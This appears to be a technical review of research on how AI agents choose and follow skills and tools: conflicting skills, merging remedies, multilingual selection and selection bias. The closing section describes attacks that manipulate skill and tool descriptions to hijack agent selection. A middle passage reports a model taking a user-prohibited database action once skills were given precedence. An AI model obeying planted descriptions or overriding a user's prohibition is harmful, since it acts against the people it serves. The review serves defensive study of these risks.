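With one skill loaded, the models followed 93% to 99% of its rules. Adding a second skill for the same job lowered this to 61% or 62% on every model. The longer prompt did not cause the drop, since adding a skill for a different job made no difference. The contradictions between the skills explain little of the drop, because the models also did 28 to 35 points worse on the five rules in each skill that they could have followed with both skills loaded.

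Most of the loss came from takeover, in which the output follows all three exclusive rules of one skill and none of the other's. Takeover happened in 45% to 78% of outputs. When asked for a commit message about an audit log, Qwen3-4B followed all six rules of `ticket-first-commits` and only the shared rule of `conventional-commits`, or seven of the twelve rules. That 58% is close to the average for all the models. Larger models did no better. The takeover rate was 78% for Qwen3-4B, 73% for Qwen3-235B and 77% for GPT-4.1.

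The kind of text mattered much more. One skill took over in every daily status update on all seven models, but in at most 19% of database queries on any model. The query rules applied to different parts of the same statement, so they were easier to combine.

The order of the two files often decided which skill won, but models favoured different positions. The first skill won 77% of takeovers on GPT-4.1 and 74% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and 3% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Switching models could therefore reverse the result with the same skills. Yan and colleagues found that list order hardly affected which skill an agent opened, but the order of the loaded files may still affect which one it follows.

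### The effect of worked examples

Models tend to copy a skill's worked example, which shows a finished text in that skill's format. On six of the models, removing the examples from both skill files lowered the takeover rate from 45–78% to 7–41%. Part of this drop may occur because some models follow each skill less well without its example, and a model that misses rules of both skills produces fewer complete takeovers. With only one skill loaded, Phi-4-mini followed 95% of that skill's exclusive rules with the example and 70% without it. But Qwen3-235B followed a single skill almost as well without the example, and its takeover rate still fell from 73% to 41%.

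Razmara and colleagues then removed the example from only one of the two skills. The skill that kept its example accounted for 67% to 93% of the takeovers, and moving the example to the other skill changed which skill took over. The exception was Phi-4-mini, which kept following whichever skill came second.

After both complete skills were copied into a single file, one skill still took over in 34% to 73% of outputs. Ending each skill's file with the same example, which followed the rules of both skills, lowered that to between 1% and 15%.

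Examples are only part of the explanation. The researchers also tested skills with no examples and no contradictory or entangled rules. The rate at which four of the six models fully followed both sets of exclusive rules was still 24 to 33 points lower than their single-skill results predicted.

### Five ways to keep both skills' rules

Using a hook to block one of the skills before it loads avoids the conflict, but the agent then loses that skill's compatible rules. Razmara and colleagues looked for ways to keep those rules. The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen model and GPT-4.1. "Rules followed" is the share of the ten achievable rules that an output follows, and an output is fully correct if it follows all ten.

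| What the model received | Qwen3-4B, rules followed | Qwen3-4B, fully correct | GPT-4.1, rules followed | GPT-4.1, fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both files | 58.1% | 0% | 58.9% | 1% |
| Both files and a stated priority | 62.1% | 0% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Both files and an instruction to apply both | 69.5% | 4% | 88.6% | 21% |
| One combined list of rules, no examples | 78.6% | 7% | 89.7% | 30% |
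| Both files, each ending with the same shared example | 92.9% | 60% | 89.9% | 60% |
| One file, merged by the model itself | 79.3% | 10% | 94.7% | 57% |
| One file, merged by Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.4% | 87% | 99.4% | 94% |

The priority instruction specified which skill takes precedence when the two conflict and required the model to follow all other rules from both. It barely helped, and one skill still dominated in 36% to 82% of outputs across the seven models.

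Telling the model that the skills were complementary and that it must apply both stopped takeover on the two large models. But these models followed both entangled rules in only about a third of outputs, and when the skills contradicted each other, they often followed the wrong one. A user would get most of the required lines but seldom a message that met every rule.

A program makes the combined list by copying the rules of both skills into one file, leaving out the examples and adding a line that gives one skill priority when they conflict. Making the list requires no model, and on most models the list worked about as well as the instruction to apply both skills, or better.

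Merging the files with Claude Opus 5.5 was the only remedy that worked almost perfectly on all seven models, which followed 96% to 99% of the achievable rules. Other models wrote worse merged files, mainly because their examples contained mistakes. Of the 32 examples that Claude wrote, 30 followed all ten rules, compared with 17 of GPT-4.1's and none of Mistral-7B's. Adding a correct example to the combined list raised compliance by 12 to 17 percentage points, but an incorrect one helped little or not at all. Someone who merges two skills should therefore check the example at least as carefully as the rules.

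When the models wrote a text with one skill and then revised it with the other, they followed only 53% to 67% of the achievable rules.

The researchers also added a fixed list of numbers to the output of one layer in three small models to try to change which skill each model followed. This switched the skill in 38% to 49% of takeovers, while random changes of the same size did so in at most 3%. It rarely made a model follow both skills, which suggests that these models treat the two files as alternatives.

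### How far the results apply to real agents

SkillClash shows that takeover can happen, but its rates probably don't carry over to everyday use. The researchers wrote the skills themselves and put exactly one contradiction in each pair. The outputs were short texts, and most of the rules concerned their form. Both skill files were in the prompt from the start, so the models never had to open a skill, use a tool or work through several steps. Claude Opus 5.5 was the only one of the newest models tested, and it only merged files.

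Razmara and colleagues found a smaller effect when they reanalysed Yan and colleagues' published runs. When Claude Code used both skills, it met the installed skill's exclusive requirements about 8 points less often than in the matching run with that skill alone. The agents chose which skills to open, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

A conflicting rule does not always have a measurable effect. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports on 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. A rule in CLAUDE.md told the agent to start every function with the comment `// @tracked`. In some sessions, the agent also had an AGENTS.md file in context that prohibited ordinary comments inside functions. This did not detectably change how often the agent added the marker, and the statistical analysis favoured no effect by at least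 ten to one. But the marker rule was specific and came with a reason, an internal audit system, so the agent could sensibly treat it as an exception to a general preference for clean code, whereas two complete formats for the same document are harder to reconcile.

### Merging public skills with SkillFusion

Real skills don't come with labels that show which rules conflict. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, describe a system that finds the conflicts and merges the skills before an agent uses them:

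1. A model splits each skill into single rules. It records each rule's type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and its scope, which is the set of situations where it applies. It also looks for unstated rules in the skill's scripts.
2. The system selects pairs of rules from different skills that have the same type and overlapping scopes. It adds some pairs that this filter could wrongly exclude, such as those with an uncertain type or very similar wording.
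3. A model labels each pair as a hard conflict, a soft conflict, redundant or compatible. If it is less than 65% confident, it reconsiders the pair with instructions to be sceptical.
4. For a hard conflict, a model writes a condition that says when each rule applies, or sets a priority if both apply in the same situations. It combines rules in a soft conflict into one and checks the result against both originals. If two rules are redundant, it keeps the more complete one.
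5. The system shortens the merged instructions and writes a new name and description, so that agents can still find the skill. It keeps the original scripts.

Two skills can seem to conflict when their rules apply to different tasks. For example, one spreadsheet skill recommends `openpyxl`, an add-on Python library, for editing workbooks, while another permits only Python's standard library for auditing them. A merged skill can include both rules and specify the task each applies to.

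SkillFusion merged five public skills into one file for each of three benchmarks, which cover spreadsheets, web browsing and software repair. It raised task success by 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points, respectively, over a simpler method in which a model merged the skills, criticised the result and revised it. On the spreadsheet tasks, simply joining the five files together did worse than using no skills. On software repair, the best single skill for each task, chosen after seeing the results, beat SkillFusion's merged file.

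Merging the skills helped much more in a test with many rules. The researchers generated four programming skills from principles that included deliberate opposites, such as keeping code very short and checking inputs thoroughly. As the total number of rules rose from 20 to 140, success on short Python tasks fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with the unmerged skills, but only from 82.5% to 70.8% with the merged ones.

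These comparisons used one merged file for each method and set of skills. The reported uncertainty covers repeated attempts at the tasks but not repeated merges, so a second merge of the same skills could score differently.

SkillFusion found few outright contradictions in the public skills. Across the three sets, it labelled 7 pairs of rules as hard conflicts, 239 as soft conflicts and 37 as redundant. It probably missed some, because in a separate check against human labels it found 50 of 60 incompatible pairs. It also wrongly flagged 9 of 240 compatible pairs. Comparing every possible pair found 55 of the 60 but wrongly flagged 24 compatible pairs. On the Python tasks, skills merged using every-pair comparison also kept fewer of the original rules (72% compared with 90%), probably because the system resolved conflicts that did not exist.

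The merged skills kept or covered 92% to 95% of the original rules in the three public sets, so an office that merged its minutes skills this way might still lose the rule about pay.

### When a person should choose the rule

Some conflicts can be resolved by checking the facts. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes two conflicting programming rules. One required code to release every object of a certain kind after use, and the other prohibited releasing network clients that came from a shared factory. The developers checked how the software framework behaved and narrowed the first rule. A model with access to the documentation could do the same.

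Other conflicts depend on what an organisation wants. For example, meeting-minutes might leave out pay, while another skill requires a full record of every decision, including those about salaries. The right choice depends on who will read the minutes and what the board is willing or legally required to disclose. If both rules apply in the same situations, SkillFusion tells its model to prioritise whichever gives more correct results, but that test doesn't help here because neither rule is more accurate. Once the model has merged the files, the agent sees one consistent rule and has no reason to ask which rule to follow.

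Razmara and colleagues avoided this problem by telling each merging model which skill was primary, so their high scores depend on somebody having already made that decision. In practice, the merging system could list the hard conflicts and ask the skills' owner to settle them, which would not take long with seven questions for 15 skills.

Which instruction an agent follows matters most when one permits an action and another prohibits it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested conflicts between a skill and a saved note about the user's wishes. In some cases, the skill required an action that the note prohibited, such as changing a database without approval. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B declined to act in 72% of those runs, while Llama-3.3-70B acted in 97%.

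Pandey then added a general statement that skills take precedence over saved notes. GPT-OSS-20B took the prohibited action in 90% of runs with this statement, although it did not mention permissions or safety. A developer who adds such a line to settle conflicts over formatting might unintentionally remove a user's safeguard. The statement also failed to settle ordinary conflicts reliably. The smallest of the three models followed the skill in fewer than half of the conflicts over facts and procedures.

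The models told the user nothing about a conflict in 89% of all runs and stopped to ask in about 6%. Most runs produced only a tool call, so the models might have disclosed more if they had gone on to write a final reply. Even so, a system that needs a person's decision should ask for it before the agent starts.

### Skills against system and project instructions

A skill can also conflict with the system prompt or with a project file such as CLAUDE.md. The most direct test comes from Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, who put two incompatible style rules in different places and recorded which one the agent followed. They used four pairs of rules and nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, for a total of 916 runs. They then ranked the five places for each model, with 1 as the strongest:

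| Where the rule was | Average rank |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project file | 2.22 |
| User's request | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 4.56 |

Skills ranked last, which is probably what most organisations would want. But only six of the nine models individually showed this grouping, and four style conflicts are a small sample. The rule was in the skill's description, so the ranking may not apply to the full text of a skill the agent has just loaded.

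A loaded skill's text reaches the model later than the system prompt, and some models favour later instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open models with conflicting single-line instructions, such as two ways of naming the fields in a file. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line from the user, a tool result or a saved note, every Qwen model usually followed the later line. OpenAI's open models mostly followed the policy. The study did not test skill files, but its results suggest that a loaded skill could override a standing policy on some models.

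The result also depended on whether the two instructions were in the same message. Of the replies that followed either instruction, 72% to 95% followed the first line when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% did when they were in separate messages. SkillClash found no such consistent preference for the first of two whole skills, so these results may not hold for longer instructions.

Numbering instructions by priority isn't dependable either. Laddha and colleagues found that none of their models followed even two priority levels in 95% of replies. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 benchmark with up to 12 levels, on which frontier models handled only about 40% of tasks correctly. Newer models may do better, but if a hook can enforce a rule that no skill should ever override, using the hook is safer.

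## Requests and descriptions in different languages

In all the examples so far, both the request and the description were in English. Many people write to agents in other languages, but public skills are mostly in English. When Wang and colleagues collected skills for R3, they found 94,966 in English and 246 in Chinese. An agent therefore often has to match a request in German or Chinese with a description in English.

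### One request in two languages

Suppose that the meeting-minutes skill is installed beside `lab-protocol`, a skill for writing up experimental procedures. One user types "Write the minutes of this meeting." A colleague types the same request in German: "Schreib das Protokoll dieser Besprechung." *Protokoll* is the ordinary German word for minutes, but it looks like the English word "protocol". The vectors below are invented and show how a weak selector could go wrong:

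| Stage | English request | German request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Shares "minutes" and "meeting" with the right description | Shares no words with either description |
| Request's vector | (12, 5) | (5, 12) |
| Similarity to `meeting-minutes`, (4, 3) | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Similarity to `lab-protocol`, (3, 4) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Agent reads the list | Finds the trigger phrase "asks for minutes" almost word for word | Has to work out that *Protokoll* means minutes here |

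Keyword search can't match a request in German to a skill description in another language. An embedding model trained on several languages should give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, but it does this better for some words and languages than for others, so a translated request can end up closer to the wrong skill. A language model that reads the list of skills can translate the request and is probably the least likely to fail. But the trigger phrase in a description won't match the user's wording, so the model has to treat the phrase as an example of what a user might mean.

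An agent can choose the right skill or tool and still use the wrong language. The meeting-minutes skill tells the agent to write "no owner" beside an action that nobody took on, and an agent that follows this literally will put English words into German minutes. Using the wrong language can also make a tool call fail, because a search for "gluten-free bread" in a Spanish menu may find nothing.

### Three errors in one score

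A model can fail to call a tool, call the wrong one, or call the right one with arguments in the wrong language. Most benchmarks count all three simply as a failed call. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, separated them. They translated BFCL's requests into several European languages, along with the argument values that come from the user's own words. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B, before any extra training, on one of their two test sets:

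| Requirement | Requests that met this and every earlier requirement | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tool | 99.6% | 0.4 points |
| Called the right tool | 91.5% | 8.1 points |
| Included every required argument | 91.5% | 0 points |
| Wrote the text arguments in the user's language | 52.3% | 39.1 points |
| Made a fully correct call | 32.3% | 20.0 points |

When the user wrote in Spanish, the model picked the wrong tool in about 8% of cases. The language of the arguments caused most of the failures, so the 32.3% is a poor measure of how well the model chose tools.

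The paper attributes about 30% of the model's failures to language, which is too low because its formula counts the calls that had the right language and failed for some other reason. Based on the figures in the table, the share is 39.1 of 67.7 points, or about 58%.

These rates don't measure how common the error is in ordinary use, because Chauhan and colleagues kept only the 832 conversation turns in which an argument needed translating or an untrained model had already made this mistake. The error rate also depends heavily on the kind of argument. On the second test set, the model used the right language for 92.3% of values from a fixed list, 61.7% of names and 48.5% of free text.

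An argument written in the user's language can also be wrong. Chauhan and colleagues treat the user's language as correct unless the tool's definition requires another, but many definitions don't mention language. If a shop's product database is in English, the agent needs to search for "gluten-free bread" even when the customer asks for *pan sin gluten*. A tool's author can prevent some of these errors by stating the expected language in each argument's description.

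### Arabic requests and Arabic tools

Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, found that models given Arabic requests did worse when the tools were translated into Arabic too. They translated BFCL into Arabic and separately varied the language of the request, the tool definitions and the system prompt. They tested five open models, including Llama-3.3-70B and three versions of Qwen3, on 14 categories of task.

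Arabic requests lowered accuracy by an average of 5% to 10%. In 392 comparisons that differed only in the language of the request, English scored higher in 350 and Arabic in 10. English tool definitions scored higher than Arabic ones in 322 comparisons and lower in 37. When the request was in Arabic, translating the tool definitions into Arabic as well usually left accuracy the same or lowered it. The language of the system prompt affected accuracy much less.

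Kubrak and colleagues suggest that the models translate an Arabic request internally and match it to the English tools they know from training. That is plausible, but the study looked only at the models' output, and translation errors could have produced the same result. A program did most of the translating, with little human review. The program also translated argument names, which gave the models more unfamiliar text to copy exactly.

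BFCL's scoring doesn't separate wrong tools from wrong arguments. Accuracy changed least on simple calls and on tasks that test only whether to call a function, and most on tasks that need several calls. This still suggests that much of the loss comes after the decision to use a tool, which fits Chauhan and colleagues' finding that the model nearly always recognised that it needed one.

### Longer tasks in Southeast Asian languages

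Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, tested agents in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and uses tools to change its records. The researchers translated parts of this setting into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino:

| What was translated | Mean success rate |
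|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.62 |
| The conversation | 0.61 |
| The tool descriptions | 0.55 |
| The conversation, tools, policies and records | 0.51 |

Translating only the conversation made almost no difference, a much better result than the Arabic one. However, this test used larger, newer models and scored the final state of the records instead of the exact wording of each call.

The third row overstates how much translating the tool descriptions lowered scores. It averages two models, while the other rows average three, and the missing one appears to be Kimi K2.5, the strongest. The paper's full results include Kimi's scores with translated tool descriptions, which average 0.78, slightly above its 0.75 in English. The other two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B, average 0.58 with everything in English and 0.55 with translated tool descriptions, a drop of about three points.

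The same problem affects Nguyen and colleagues' test of tools described in different languages. They started with English descriptions and translated those of three tools into each added language. They report that mean success fell from 0.68 with English only to 0.55 with five languages, and that most of the drop came when they added the first language, Thai. But the same two models average 0.58, not 0.68, in the main English results. In the full results, adding Thai changed their average on the airline and shop tasks by only about 0.01. Mixing languages in a tool list may lower success, but probably by much less than 0.13.

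The drop to 0.51 with everything translated is more reliable because both averages include all three models. Success ranged from 0.45 in Thai to 0.58 in Chinese. The agents also had to read translated policies and records, so it is unclear how much of the drop involved choosing tools. For GPT-5-mini, an automated judge found about six missed actions and six policy violations per 100 turns, but fewer than one call with wrong argument values.

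That last figure doesn't contradict the findings of Chauhan and colleagues. SEATauBench's software converts known values, such as a translated cabin class, back into English before it runs a tool, so a language mismatch that would cause an error in an ordinary system may not cause one in this benchmark. Some of the missed actions may also be tool calls that the agent failed to make, which the judge's categories don't separate out.

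### Searching for skills across languages

Of these studies, only R3's tests skills. Wang and colleagues wrote requests in English and Chinese for skills in both languages, and reported the results for each combination:

| Skill | Request | Right skill first, retriever only | Right skill first, with reranker | All required skills ranked at the top, with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 73.4% | 75.1% | 36.3% |
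| English | Chinese | 69.9% | 75.0% | 25.6% |
| Chinese | English | 86.7% | 93.3% | 63.6% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 79.3% | 77.2% | 60.0% |

For English skills, the retriever scored 3.5 points lower on Chinese requests than on English ones, and the reranker removed almost all of that gap. On requests that needed several skills, scores were 10.7 points lower in Chinese. The last column covers only these requests, and its percentages for English skills are consistent with 289 requests in English and 195 in Chinese.

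The high scores for Chinese skills are weak evidence of reliable selection. The percentages imply samples of only 105 English and 92 Chinese requests, and only 11 of the English requests and 10 of the Chinese ones needed several skills. Chinese skills were also rare in the library, so a Chinese skill may have had few similar skills it could be confused with. Wang and colleagues treat these two rows as diagnostic only.

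The first two rows are not a controlled comparison either, because a model wrote the English and Chinese requests separately, from different combinations of skills. Wang and colleagues think the Chinese set contains more combinations of skills that seem plausible but aren't all needed, which could explain the lower scores on requests for several skills.

Keyword search put the right skill first for only 6.0% of all requests. Language differences explain at most part of this low rate. About 46% of requests across the training and test data were in a different language from the skill. Even if keyword search had failed on all of those, it would have succeeded on only about 11% of requests in the skill's own language. The instructions for writing the requests also prohibited using a skill's name or copying its sentences, which made keyword matching hard in any language.

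### What the tool studies leave open about skills

R3's results show that a search system can find an English skill from a Chinese request. They do not show whether an agent would then load it, because Wang and colleagues did not run any agents. Most of the evidence on language comes from the other studies, which measured tool calls and so do not settle how reliably agents load skills.

Foreign-language requests could affect the choice of skills either less or more than the choice of tools. A skill has no arguments to fill in, so the most damaging error in Chauhan and colleagues' test has no exact equivalent. But an agent can write minutes without opening a skill, whereas it usually can't look up a flight without calling a tool. If a foreign-language request makes a skill's description seem even slightly less relevant, the agent may do the task without it.

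There is also a gap in the evidence on requests that mix languages, such as "Kannst du die minutes vom board call schreiben?", which an employee of a German company might type. This request could be easier to match than one entirely in German, because it contains the English keyword "minutes". The Chinese requests in R3 can't be used to check this, because the instructions for writing them banned English words apart from common abbreviations such as PDF. SEATauBench mixed languages among the tools but was not designed to test mixed requests.

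There is also little evidence on unintended activation. The Arabic benchmark includes requests that no function fits, but Kubrak and colleagues combined them with requests that a function does fit and did not report a separate rate of unneeded calls. If a model called fewer tools in Arabic, the combined result might not show it. A false friend such as *Protokoll* is an obvious case for testing unintended activation.

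### Translating requests or descriptions

The simplest remedy is to translate the request into English before selecting a skill. The Arabic results suggest that this would help weaker models, but Kubrak and colleagues did not test automatic translation, and translation mistakes would affect the choice. The system should use the translation only for selection and give the agent the original request, because the user's own words may have to appear in an argument or the finished text.

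Translating the descriptions instead has less support. It lowered accuracy in the Arabic study and did not help the two weaker models in SEATauBench. It is also easy to do inconsistently. Nguyen and colleagues checked 14,890 items in their translated shop orders and found that 2,849 (19%) had product names that differed from the catalogue. They ran their experiments before correcting this. A translated tool description that uses the wrong name for a product, status or plan could cause similar problems.

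A smaller change is to keep the English description and add a few words in the users' language, such as "Also for *Protokoll* or *Sitzungsprotokoll*." This restores a keyword match and gives the model a direct cue. None of these studies tested it, so an author would need to compare trigger rates with and without the extra words. It works best for one or two languages, since each one adds text to a list with limited space. Installing a separate translated copy of the skill is riskier, because the model would have to choose between two copies for the same requests, and the copies could end up different if somebody edits only one.

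A multilingual retriever can search a large library without any translation. R3 performs similarly on English and Chinese requests, which is encouraging, but its models were trained on thousands of requests in both languages. The result doesn't show how well a retriever trained only on English would do, or how R3 would handle Thai or Arabic.

### Further training

A developer who can train the model has more options. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, built 17,540 tasks in 29 languages around 3,571 working programming interfaces from 40 countries. About 69% of the tasks are in English, and Chinese makes up two-thirds of the rest. They trained small Qwen models on either the whole training set or only its English part, then tested them on requests in other languages. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had these F1 scores:

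| Training | Choosing tools | Filling in arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 54.2% |
| English tasks only | 88.3% | 79.6% |
| Tasks in all languages | 93.4% | 88.8% |

English training alone accounted for about three-quarters of the improvement, so a large part of what the model lacked was general skill with tools. Training in all the languages added 5 points for choosing tools and 9 for supplying their arguments. Some of this gain may come from the larger training set and its wider range of local services. Requests are usually in the language of the service's country, so the test measures tool use in many languages more than the effect of a request and description being in different languages.

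Zhang and Zhu also tested 24 models without extra training. For all of them, the most common error in choosing tools was leaving out one the task needed. These counts include the English tasks, so they don't show that other languages caused the omissions.

Chauhan and colleagues compared remedies for arguments in the wrong language. They told the model to keep the user's language, trained it on correct Spanish calls (fine-tuning), or used reinforcement learning, which rewards better calls among the model's own attempts:

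| Method | Arguments in the right language | Fully correct calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 59.9% | 36.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 79.1% | 67.4% |

The instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it left most of the errors in place. The model still tended to write values in English when the tool's documentation was in English. Fine-tuning did best, but it lowered the model's score on English maths problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged. It is uncertain which of the two training methods is better, because another comparison in the same paper reports scores of 81.2% and 66.9% for reinforcement learning.

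Both methods carried over from Spanish to languages that were not in the training data. Across Italian, Dutch and French, the average share of calls with arguments in the right language rose from 45.6% to about 58% with either method. However, fine-tuning did not help with Dutch, where the share fell by 1.9 points.

Most people who write skills or tools can't retrain the model. When an argument has a fixed set of values, they can convert the values with ordinary software, as SEATauBench does. Free-text arguments need a clear rule about language in the tool's description. To test activation, they can translate the requests from the trigger test described earlier, including the near misses, and run them in every language the team uses. Ideally, a speaker of each language should rewrite the requests, because a literal translation may contain phrases no real user would type.

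## How wording and order sway the choice, and how attackers use this

When several tools can do a job equally well, an agent often favours one of them. It may prefer a particular provider, the tool at the top of the list, or the one with the biggest claims in its description. These preferences exist even when nobody is trying to exploit them, but an outsider who understands them can steer an agent towards a tool or skill it would otherwise have passed over.

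### Five tools that do the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted 50 real programming interfaces into ten groups of five by the job they do, such as forecasting the weather or detecting a text's language. Each group came with 100 requests that any of its five tools could answer. The models received every request five times, with the list of tools rotated so that each came first once.

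A model with no preference would give each tool 20% of the calls. The researchers measured how far a model departed from that:

bias = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

K is the number of tools, and Pᵢ is the share of calls that tool i receives. Suppose five weather services receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the calls. The differences from an equal share of 20% add up to 80 points, and the bias is half of that, or 0.4. This means 40% of the calls would have to go to a different service to make the shares equal. The same formula measures position bias if Pᵢ is the share of calls that go to the tool in position i.

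| Model | Provider bias | Position bias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The averages are high for this test, although they look moderate. A model that always chose the same provider would score 0.8 for provider bias and 0 for position bias, because the rotation puts that provider in each position once. A model that always chose the first tool would score the reverse. Both models would average 0.4, and DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini come close to that.

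The rotation also helps explain why, in most groups, a model had either a strong provider bias or a strong position bias, but seldom both. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely on position when no provider stands out. That is plausible, but the measure would produce some of this pattern anyway, since a model that keeps choosing one provider necessarily spreads its choices across the positions.

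The preference was stronger for some tasks than others. Every model concentrated its calls on a single provider for geocoding, which turns addresses into coordinates, but spread them more evenly for language detection. Five of the seven models, including those from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, mostly favoured the same providers. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools GPT-3.5 preferred but did not remove the bias.

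The researchers checked that the tools in a group could do the same task, but some may still have been faster, more accurate or easier to call than others. Some of the preferences may therefore have been reasonable.

### Why order can matter for tools and hardly matter for skills

In Yan and colleagues' study of similar skills installed side by side, reversing the order changed use of the installed skill by only 0.6 points. Several differences between the two studies could explain this.

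The tools in *BiasBusters* suited each request about equally well, so position could break the tie. The paired skills had different instructions and often quite different descriptions, which gave the model other grounds for choosing between them. The models in *BiasBusters* also made at most one tool call, whereas the agents with two skills often opened both or neither.

The two studies also measure the effect of order differently. *BiasBusters* counts a preference for any position, so a model that favours the last tool scores as high as one that favours the first. Yan and colleagues report an average change over three models, in which opposite preferences could cancel out. They also tested newer models. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models showed less bias, so stronger models may depend less on order. Neither study tested these explanations.

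### How much the wording matters

Small changes to a tool's description can greatly affect how often models use it. In controlled experiments, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used tools with suitably edited descriptions more than ten times as often as tools with the original ones (*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*).

*BiasBusters* found that the number of promotional words in a description, such as "efficient" or "robust", had little to do with how often models chose the tool. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but the comparison covered 50 existing descriptions, which is too few to detect a weak relationship, and didn't change any of them. Faghih and colleagues changed the text deliberately, which is a much stronger test of whether wording affects the choice.

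*BiasBusters* measured seven features of each tool, including the length and readability of its description. Together, these explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool. The best predictor was how closely the description's meaning matched the request, but even this link was clear for only some models.

Blankenstein and colleagues also altered the tools' descriptions. For Gemini, replacing the most popular tool's description with random text changed the distribution of calls by 0.42 on the same scale as the bias measure. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools changed it by 0.34. The swap reversed the two tools' popularity in one group but made almost no difference in another. Changing only the names had a smaller and less predictable effect.

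Replacing all the names and descriptions with random text made the models' choices more uneven. Evidently, the models did not choose at random when they had little information.

Some preferences may come from training. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service, that service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an equal share. A provider that many web pages discuss could gain a similar advantage without changing its description.

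### Filtering first, then choosing at random

To reduce bias, Blankenstein and colleagues use a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to list the tools that can answer the request, and ordinary software then picks one at random. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, this reduced the average bias from 0.38 to 0.09.

They tested the filter separately on 1,000 requests, each with eight tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the filter kept, 99.6% were suitable, and it kept 88.6% of all the suitable tools. It found exactly the right set for 69% of requests. The omissions matter for fairness because a tool that the filter leaves out can't be picked.

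Picking at random makes sense only if the remaining tools are equally good. If one weather service is slower or costs twice as much, a random choice will still send it an equal share of the requests. The method also relies on each tool's description of what it can do, so a tool with a false description could pass the filter.

### Getting onto the shortlist and being chosen

Suppose somebody wants an agent to choose their skill for the wrong reasons. They publish a minute-writing skill in a registry, a public catalogue from which people or agents can install skills. They control that entry's text but not the other skills, the search system, the agent's model or what users type.

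When an agent searches the registry for help with a board call, the attacker's skill has to pass two stages. The search has to put it on the shortlist, and the model then has to choose it over the others:

P(success) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen, if shortlisted)

If the attacker's skill reaches the shortlist for 80% of requests and the model chooses it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 40% of requests. To succeed for 80% of requests, the attacker would need a rate of about 89% at each stage, assuming the two rates are equal.

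The stages also reward different wording. The search favours text that resembles the request, but every good entry on the shortlist resembles the request, so the model needs another reason to prefer the attacker's. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, showed this with an attack called ToolHijacker. They wrote one part of a tool's description for each stage and tested the parts separately on 100 versions of one request, with GPT-4o making the choice:

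| What the description contained | Shortlisted | Chosen | Chosen when shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the part written for the search | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Only the part written for the model | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

An attack can therefore do very well at one stage and still fail. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same with skills. An attack that combined earlier techniques for the two stages reached the shortlist 90% of the time but succeeded in only 37% of tasks. The paper's own attack reached the shortlist 93% of the time and succeeded in 74% of tasks. By these figures, agents chose the attacker's skill once it was shortlisted 41% of the time with the combined attack and 80% with the paper's own.

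### Four tests of manipulated descriptions

Two other studies looked at the model's choice without a search before it. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ToolTweak*, used the same ten groups of tools as *BiasBusters*. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, used 100 skills from ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw. The four studies defined success differently, so their percentages don't form a ranking:

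| Study | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | A new tool's name and description | The tool is shortlisted, then chosen | 96% and 85% in two libraries, with GPT-4o |
| Sneh and colleagues | One of five equivalent tools' name and description | The model chooses it | From about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model |
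| Saha and colleagues | One sentence added to a copied skill's description | The agent chooses the copy over the original | 77.6%, where no preference would give 50% |
| Wen and colleagues | A copied skill's name and description | The copy is shortlisted, then chosen | 74.2% |

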